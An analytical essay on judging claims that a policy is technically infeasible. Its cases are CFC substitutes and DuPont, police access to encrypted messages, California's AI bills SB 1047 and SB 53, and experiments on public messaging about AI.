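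In 2002 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that no country could be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons. In a more detailed analysis included in the National Research Council's 2012 report, a group of seismologists judged that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide tests of one to ten kilotons in underground cavities, and that existing instruments would probably detect any attempt. These findings did not settle whether smaller tests would matter, and the Senate has not approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

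The treaty was still not in force as of September 2026 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). That month the United States set off conventional explosives underground, which The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) describes as an attempt to get better at detecting small nuclear tests. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion imitated a muffled test of the kind that China is allegedly conducting in secret. Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* treats the allegation as unconfirmed.

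## CFC substitutes and encrypted messages: two verdicts that something could not be done

Extra money for seismology eventually changed what monitors could detect. Money also mattered in the dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays and to clean circuit boards. Manufacturers already knew of substitutes but saw no profit in making them. The largest manufacturer, the American company DuPont, called restrictions on CFCs impractical in the 1970s but supported them from 1986. Computer scientists have argued since 1997 that nobody can give the police a way into encrypted messages without making everyone less secure, and that verdict has so far held.

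### DuPont before 1986

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and asked the government to wait two or three years for that research. A spokesman warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans and contributed over $8 billion a year to the economy.

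Part of this warning was soon tested. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer companies followed. Federal agencies proposed to phase out nonessential aerosol uses, and DuPont complained that the schedule left it without a short-term replacement. American aerosol makers switched to other propellants anyway.

The remaining uses looked harder to replace. In 1979 the RAND Corporation and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs at any price. RAND put the limit at 25% and the committee at 50%. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article by the policy scholar Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that expert opinion varied widely at the time. But people who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's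 claims.

DuPont had much of that knowledge. It had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s, and in 1980 it published a finding that several compounds were environmentally safe and physically suitable for some, but not all, uses of CFCs. Then it stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. The threat of regulation had also receded. New reports from the National Academy lowered the estimate of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration did not want more rules.

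Heckert was probably right about the market, since few customers would pay extra for a substitute while CFCs stayed cheap and legal. But regulators were less likely to ban CFCs if they thought nothing could replace them. DuPont expected no regulation, so it did not develop substitutes, and without substitutes regulation looked reckless. This very likely delayed the substitutes. It is hard to say how much it delayed the rules, because the weaker science and the change of government would have delayed them anyway.

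### A new market for old compounds

In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it, but public alarm revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model the effects of continued growth in CFC production, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. The company said that neither the market nor regulators had given producers enough reason to switch from CFCs, and that with the right incentives they could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years.

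The statement referred to the compounds in the 1980 study, not to a new breakthrough in chemistry, and the five years were for toxicity tests, new factories and redesigned equipment. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's motive was commercial, though European manufacturers suspected it was hiding a breakthrough. Overcapacity had kept the price of CFCs flat in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont earned little from the two main kinds. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it would have fewer competitors because they would be harder to make. Buyers of refrigerators would hardly notice the increase, because the coolant was a small part of the price, so DuPont only needed governments to make everyone switch.

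The expected market for CFC substitutes changed first, and much of the engineering came later. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, point out that in 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, which went into most new American car air conditioners from 1991. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives began long before governments signed a treaty and made it easier to agree on one. That is true of identifying the compounds, but DuPont stopped developing them when it expected no regulation and resumed when regulation seemed likely.

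No company sold more CFCs than DuPont, so its support for limits in 1986 would have seemed to an outsider to go against its own interests. Someone who knew its profit margins would have seen that it had a good deal to gain from limits, but the claim about substitutes was still true.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported it but said that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. According to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and three weeks after the refusal DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

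A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company didn't need to, because it had chosen its direction in 1986. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. In June 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000.

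DuPont still called deadlines infeasible when they did not suit it. In January 1990, it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's collection of such warnings. In October 1991, after new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, the company chose 1996 as its own deadline (*Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, Los Angeles Times, 1991).

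DuPont also told Congress to be skeptical of claims that industry could manage without HCFCs, a less harmful group of chemicals that DuPont planned to sell as substitutes. Congress restricted them anyway. Meanwhile, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement, electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont's views on what was feasible seem to have depended a lot on what it could sell.

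### Asking the engineers after the law has passed

The Montreal Protocol created expert panels to advise governments when they reviewed its limits. The organizers of the technology panel decided in late 1988 that private companies had most of the relevant knowledge. They set up a separate group for each main use, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams, and recruited mostly engineers from companies that used the chemicals. CFC producers could not join until 1990, because negotiators distrusted them. The groups worked on narrow questions, such as whether a particular technology could replace a particular chemical in one application.

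Companies seldom lend their best engineers to a regulator that wants to restrict them. Parson attributes the companies' cooperation mainly to timing. The treaty already required a 50% cut, so companies needed replacements quickly, and the panel let them work on the problem with competitors without breaking antitrust law. The engineers also learned where the market was going and earned the respect of their peers.

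Members had different interests but overlapping knowledge. A company with a substitute to sell wanted a fast transition and might exaggerate how ready its product was. A company that would have to buy the substitute had reason to object, and its engineers knew enough to catch the exaggeration. In Lupia's account, a speaker with a stake in the outcome can be believable if someone might check the claim, and here rivals checked the claims.

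The panel repeatedly reported that governments could cut further and faster than people had thought, and its estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined all the panels' findings into options for amending the treaty, including a complete phase-out, which governments adopted in London the next year. Engineers took what they had learned back to their industries, and companies often cut their use before the law required it. Within 15 years ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by 95%.

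Parson observes that assessments of technology can change what they assess far more than assessments of science can. By looking for ways to make cuts, the engineers made larger cuts feasible. The assessments were less useful when their members thought they could still block new controls, which led to technically weak reports, or when a finding could determine whether a particular company succeeded or failed, which gave members a reason to withhold information. The 1979 studies had also surveyed and interviewed people in industry, but companies could then still hope to avoid regulation by saying that large cuts were impossible.

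### How often warnings about cost come true

The CFC case alone can't show how reliable industry warnings usually are, though people who distrust such warnings often cite it. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared official cost forecasts for 28 environmental and safety rules with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

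The two main American agencies in the study, though, underestimated the cost per unit, such as per factory or per ton of pollution, about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules had less effect than the agencies expected, as when companies did not comply. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, however, agencies consistently overestimated the cost per unit.

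Those were governments' forecasts. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, cites a 1997 review by Hart Hodges that focused on industry forecasts for 12 rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Harrington and colleagues objected that Hodges sometimes compared an early forecast with a later one instead of with actual costs. The White House budget office reviewed 40 American rules in 2005 and found that official forecasts were too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12.

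Simpson argues that even if a large majority of forecasts were too high, this would not prove bias. Suppose a type of rule costs $80 million nine times out of ten and $280 million the tenth time. An agency that always forecasts the average cost, $100 million, is unbiased but too high in 90% of cases. Averaging the ratios of forecast to cost can also mislead. If a forecast is $100 million and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is unbiased, but the average ratio is 1.33. Simpson used a test that avoids both problems and found no statistically significant bias in 18 official forecasts, though a bias could easily go undetected in such a small sample. Simpson thinks the larger problem is that the forecasts are inaccurate.

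*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), the latest of these reviews, covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Companies complied with 10 of the rules in ways the agency had not expected, and for six the agency had paid too little attention to new technology. The agency can also expect too much of new technology. Its forecast for a 2010 renewable fuel rule relied on large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but producers made far less than forecast.

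The CFC forecasts erred in both directions. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) found that estimates from 1986 greatly overstated the cost of limiting the two main CFCs but slightly understated it for a third, CFC-113. Estimates from August 1988, after the treaty, seem to have been too low. The early overestimates may not have been false alarms, because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, industries that win a delay can use it to find cheaper methods. If regulators had acted at once, the cost might have been close to the forecast. An insider who correctly judges a measure too expensive today can therefore be wrong to conclude that it always will be.

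### Why access for the police weakens everyone's security

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company that carries the message can't read it, so it can't show it to the police. Officials in several countries have asked companies to design their systems so that officials with a warrant can read these messages. Specialists call this exceptional access. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), written by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, argues that exceptional access would cause three problems.

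Giving the police access to encrypted messages would reverse some of the best recent security practices. Many services now delete each decryption key right after use, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. For the police to read old messages, someone would have to keep a way to unlock them.

It would also make systems more complicated, and every added feature can interact with others to create weaknesses. Hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to build and test the new features. Testing would be harder than usual because the police would normally use the features in secret.

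The third problem is theft, because whoever holds keys that open everyone's messages becomes an attractive target. Engineers normally protect such keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but the police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical. Abelson and colleagues mention that Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, itself a system for helping the authorities. They also ask what a company should do if China demands the same access as Britain.

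They ask whether anyone could build such a system "without creating unacceptable risk", not whether anyone could build one at all. How much risk to accept is partly a political question, like the number of inspections in a test-ban treaty. But they explain where the risks come from, and they ask officials to publish a specific design that other people can test.

Many of the same experts had written a similar report in 1997, when the American government wanted companies to leave copies of encryption keys with trusted third parties, so the two reports are not independent. Abelson and colleagues say their earlier findings helped persuade policymakers to drop the idea, but also that the government gave up in 2000 because of pressure from industry and resistance from allies. Their verdict may have mattered less than the pressure from industry. The opposing side also made feasibility judgments.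 In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but by 2015 surveillance was more effective than ever.

### Britain's scanning power and its order to Apple

Britain's Online Safety Bill proposed to let the regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to scan for child sexual abuse material. WhatsApp, Signal and other services warned that they would have to leave the country if the law made them weaken their encryption. The government responded with an amendment requiring Ofcom to get a report from a "skilled person" before issuing an order, according to Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*.

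On September 6, 2023, the junior minister Stephen Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was "technically feasible". Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk* also quotes him as saying the government had no intention of weakening encryption. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital privacy, took the statement as an admission that the technology did not exist.

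That reading is reasonable, but the government kept the power, so it had only agreed to wait. A minister who wants a power has little reason to say that nobody can use it safely yet, so the statement is better evidence than another warning from WhatsApp would be. It is still not very strong evidence, because the services' threat to leave gave the government a separate reason to back down.

The government has since sought access to stored data under a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act allows ministers to give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government used one against Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud account on the user's own devices. Apple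 withdrew the option for British users in February 2025.

The government argued before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) that even confirming or denying the notice's existence would damage national security. On November 19, 2026, the judges rejected this argument and confirmed that the notice existed. They have not yet heard the case on whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says that a hearing is likely in the first half of 2027 and that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21.

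The outcome for British users fits the computer scientists' argument. Apple can give the authorities data only if it holds the keys, and a hacker or a dishonest employee might then get them too. Apple removed the protection for the whole country, not just for suspects. But the contents of the notice are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple could have complied in a less damaging way.

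### Four tests for a claim that something can't be done

The two disputes suggest four questions to ask about any such claim.

| Question | DuPont on replacing CFCs, around 1980 | Computer scientists on police access, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker gain if people believe it? | Yes, DuPont sold CFCs | Not much for most of the 15, though technology companies that agree with them do |
| Can outsiders check the reasoning? | Partly, since DuPont published a list of compounds but knew the costs better than anyone | Yes, the risks are set out in public |
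| Do independent experts agree? | They seemed to, but relied on industry for facts | Widely, though many of the authors had already worked together |
| Could money or effort change the answer? | Yes, in about five years | It could reduce the risks but not remove them |

The speaker's interest is the easiest thing to check, and it helps listeners decide how much to discount a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false. DuPont had a stake in both its pessimism in 1980 and its optimism in 1986, and only the optimism proved correct. Twelve of the fifteen computer scientists worked at universities, but one worked at Microsoft and another at a digital rights group. A listener who dismissed their argument because of those affiliations would have learned nothing about whether a stolen key opens everyone's messages.

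Agreement among experts would have misled people about CFCs. In 1979 RAND and the National Academy supported the industry's position, and both had good reputations and little to gain. But they got much of their information from the companies, so their support was weaker evidence than it appeared. Agreement is more convincing when it comes from experts who know the technology and would prefer a different answer, as Hans Bethe did in the dispute over hidden nuclear tests.

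Open reasoning helps because it shows which reasons a claim depends on. DuPont's objection to substitutes was mostly about price, and a law that applied to every manufacturer could deal with that. Some of the computer scientists' objections might also be overcome with effort. For example, better testing could catch more of the mistakes that complexity causes. But as long as a key exists that can open everyone's messages, someone may steal or misuse it. A government that wants access has to accept that risk, though it may decide the access is worth it.

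The lack of a safe design after so many years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verdict may have discouraged people from trying. The argument about stolen keys is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried. Similarly, the lack of finished CFC substitutes was little evidence of whether companies could make them. A regulator could have learned more by asking DuPont what it would take. In 1986 the company said it would take incentives and about five years, and it might have said much the same in 1980.

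## California's SB 1047: experts who called a bill unworkable

In 2024 California nearly enacted the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February, and the legislature passed it in late August. By then some prominent computer scientists had said parts of it were impossible to carry out, while others at least as prominent had called it sensible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

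### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In June 2024, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that computing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning was large and cost more than $10 million.

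Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for danger. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

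The state's attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A company that had spent $200 million on computing therefore risked a penalty of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat, plus damages. Developers had to take reasonable care, which a court would judge partly by comparing their precautions with those of their competitors.

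### Objections about feasibility

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". One of its examples was right. An early version exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but developers had to establish that a model lacked them before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Assembly committee quoted the objection in June and deleted the exemption, which made the bill stricter.

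The Chamber also complained about the shutdown rule. Developers of open models let anyone download and run them, and can't switch off other people's copies. The committee responded by limiting the rule to copies under the developer's control. Seven weeks later, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, repeated the objection the next day. Wiener told Lofgren, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that developers had no duty to shut down models that had left their possession.

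Li also wrote that no developer could predict every possible use of its model. That is true, but Marcus answered in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not ask for this. It concerned a few severe harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them. Eight California members of Congress also told Newsom, in a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), that certifying certain outcomes would be difficult or impossible without violating users' privacy.

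The Assembly committee's own staff raised a harder problem, which was that a developer would remain responsible for its model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing as the original training. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The staff estimated from OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, begins to change a model's behavior. They wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. Later amendments eased the duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", but the effects of fine-tuning remained just as hard to predict.

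Lofgren's best argument, made in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), was that the necessary standards and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped" and that the federal guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the federal standards agency, NIST, had published a detailed draft, and that AI companies had already promised to do similar tests. He added that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, they would never legislate.

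They could both be right, because tests that are too crude to prove a model safe may still reveal that it is dangerous. Immature tests are a good reason not to require a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one for not requiring reasonable care. A legal duty to test might also have improved the tests, much as the Montreal Protocol gave engineers a reason to find substitutes for CFCs.

After the legislature amended the bill in August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that it had greatly improved but still called AI safety an unsolved technical challenge. They also argued that a state law would hardly hinder anyone trying to build a weapon, since people could publish models in another state and Californians could download them. Wiener had already pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That would cover the large American companies,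 but not a foreign developer that did no business there.

### Objections about harm and jurisdiction

Several of the best-known critics objected to the bill's approach or predicted that it would do harm, but did not say it was infeasible. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but SB 1047 was not. He preferred rules against particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Meta had a stake in the outcome as a leading developer of open models.

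OpenAI objected mainly to the idea of a state law. It argued that risks to national security, such as the spread of biological weapons, were a matter for the federal government (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It also warned that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision and had acknowledged that the bill could be implemented (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

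A legislator who counted all these critics as experts calling the bill unworkable would have overcounted. The critics were also less independent than they looked. Li's article appeared on August 6 and Lofgren's letter is dated August 7. By August 9, CalChamber (2024) was citing both in its campaign. The eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom on August 15. On August 21, OpenAI said it was joining other labs, experts and members of California's congressional delegation in opposing the bill (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*).

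Lovely adds in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the members' letter and a statement by former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi both cited Li prominently. Neither mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the bill. Pelosi may have had her own reason to oppose it, since Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener was interested in her seat and might have to run against her daughter. Lofgren and Eshoo, however, said they had relied on their committee's staff of scientists, engineers and lawyers, so their judgment probably did not come only from Li.

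### Experts and employees in favor

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. Bengio called it "technically sound" in Fortune (2024). Wiener's office quoted Hinton in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* as saying the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise and its risks. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

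The employees who still worked at these companies supported rules that would bind their own employers, so their letter is partly a statement against interest. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, also supported the bill. Anthropic asked for substantial changes and got some of them. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, though some parts still seemed ambiguous to him. Even this lukewarm endorsement is fairly good evidence that the bill was workable, because Anthropic would have had to comply with it and had examined it closely enough to ask for amendments.

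### What voters and legislators did

Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on what the questions said.

| Who paid for the poll | What respondents heard about the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation (California, late August) | Companies must test advanced AI, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they took no appropriate precautions | 70% |
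| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill (California) | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards | 77% |
| Economic Security Project, a sponsor (registered voters nationwide) | Much the same | 78% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent (California) | A new agency would decide how companies can develop AI, small startups could face fines of tens of millions, and some say companies would leave | 28% (46% opposed) |

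The Chamber's question was misleading about small startups, few of which could spend $100 million training one model. The questions from the bill's supporters mentioned no costs or drawbacks. Most respondents had probably thought little about the bill before the pollster described it, so a gap of up to 50 points reflects the wording more than public opinion.

None of the poll questions mentioned that experts considered the bill unworkable, so the polls can't show how voters would have responded to that claim. In the AI Policy Institute's polls, support rose from about 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% at the end of August, while criticism of the bill was most intense. This suggests the critics did not turn the public against the bill, but perhaps only because few people were listening to them.

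Most legislators heard the critics and voted for the bill anyway. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. The eight additional votes against it in the Senate may reflect the experts' objections, the opposition of prominent Democrats in Congress, or lobbying. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill received. If at least six Assembly members withheld their votes because of the criticism, then it also prevented the bill from getting a veto-proof majority there.

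### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not call the bill unworkable. Li had also attacked the threshold, calling it arbitrary, but she thought the bill might cover too much because she feared the threshold would eventually catch university researchers.

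Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) similarly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Like Lofgren, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Lofgren had described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy", and Newsom used the same phrase to describe AI itself.

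Newsom's stated reasons for the veto hardly mention the technical feasibility claims that critics had pressed all summer. He left out their objections to the kill switch, their claim that developers could not predict every use of a model, and their warnings about damage to open-source development. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and he disagreed with OpenAI and the members of Congress on jurisdiction, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He seems to have relied on experts more for the view that the bill had the wrong target.

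### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, would help the state develop an evidence-based approach, according to Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024). Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, would now help set the terms for its replacement. This gave her more influence over the agenda than any expert could get by persuading voters, though she had also publicly offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

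The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification of companies' safety claims. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
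| Safety plan | Developer must write, follow and publish one | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Kept |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required for models the developer controls | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
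| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

The feasibility objections explain only some of these changes. Immature tests are a reason to drop the ban on risky releases, since regulators would need tests to enforce it. But SB 53 also dropped the duty to be able to shut down a model, which a developer can plainly do when the model runs on its own computers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they had this ability, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The legislature also left out audits, although the working group had recommended independent verification. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

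The computing threshold is the detail hardest to reconcile with the veto message. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 largely because it singled out models by size, then signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have changed his mind, since the working group considered such thresholds useful in combination with other criteria. He may also have minded the threshold less because the new law attached lighter duties to it.

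### Experts, lobbyists or the state's economy?

SB 1047 did well in most polls but failed after well-known experts criticized it, which fits the idea that experts' verdicts matter more to officials than to voters. But most legislators heard the same verdicts and passed the bill, so at best the case shows that experts influenced one official with a veto. Industry lobbying and the large amount of money the state had at stake are also good explanations for the veto. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Newsom begins his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a single AI-related sector paid an estimated $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023, according to a Chamber of Commerce article on Publicnow.

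SB 53 doesn't settle the matter, because it had the experts' approval but was also much cheaper for companies. A bill that independent experts endorsed and the industry strongly opposed would be a better test.

Documents from the governor's office could help more. Early drafts of the veto message, and the advice that state agencies gave Newsom, would show whether his staff started from concerns about immature tests, from concerns about jobs and tax revenue, or from a decision they then had to justify. His calendar and correspondence would show whether he consulted Li before making up his mind or only recruited her afterwards. Lobbying disclosures list who paid whom, but researchers would also need the lobbyists' briefing papers to see whether lobbyists passed the experts' arguments on to Newsom. The notes behind the House science committee's staff memo on the bill could show how much Lofgren's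 judgment drew on independent scientists and how much on companies.

The dates on these papers matter as much as their contents, because Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. If papers from June or July contain the same criticisms, Newsom's staff withheld objections that Wiener might have been able to meet. If the criticisms first appear in late September, they may have been written to justify a veto Newsom had already chosen for other reasons.

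## AI messages tested on the public

Researchers who test messages about AI have usually studied what persuades people that AI is dangerous. They have rarely tested whether people stop wanting limits on AI after being told that limits are impossible. Similarly, the pollsters who asked Californians about SB 1047 did not tell them that some experts considered the bill unworkable. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from a few randomized experiments, some focus groups and many polls.

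### Experiments with arguments and speakers

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults to test the argument that America must not fall behind China in AI. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by the AI governance research center GovAI, reports the results. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles. The first urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

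Respondents then rated two statements, one in favor of more military AI and one in favor of cooperating with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. Neither the official's article nor Hawking's significantly changed either answer. Musk's article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which is a smaller shift than it sounds because agreement was weak to begin with. Each article paired a different speaker with a different text, so it is unclear whether readers were responding to Musk or to the wording. The result may also be due to chance, because testing three articles on two statements makes six comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in four.

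The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Many respondents saw no need to choose between racing and cooperating, although people who argue that America can't slow down because of China assume that it must. Americans in 2018 weakly favored cooperation even though they thought it slightly less likely than not. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on various AI problems, the average answers ranged from 40% to 48%.

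A later experiment, for a master's dissertation at Oxford, measured whether people thought regulation would work. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce the risks, and one mixed the two. All three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the government approves new drugs. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The student's analysis suggests that the hopeful article increased support partly because readers found it more credible and were more likely to think regulation would work.

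The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most, while hopeful feelings seemed to reduce it. Good news about safety research may therefore increase support for a regulator but reduce it for a pause.

These results are tentative, because the student tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and wrote only one article of each kind. The student also did not randomize whether people believed regulation works, so those who already liked regulation may have been more willing to call it effective. The analysis of why generals influence the public has the same weakness.

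Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker separately from the message, which neither earlier experiment did. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental harms, or nothing. In each of the first two groups, half got the message from a scientist and half from a journalist reporting scientists' findings. The table shows the effects on two scales, each running from −100 to 100.

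| Message | Belief that AI will help the environment | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +21 | −4 (not significant) |
| Costs | −29 | +5 |

The results were much the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. An executive's name might still matter, since neither speaker had an obvious stake and both were passing on scientific findings. Comparing the two columns, readers changed their minds a good deal about AI's effect on the environment, but only slightly about a policy for dealing with it. If beliefs about feasibility work in the same way, support for a measure would fall by only a few points even if an insider convinced a lot of people that it was impossible.

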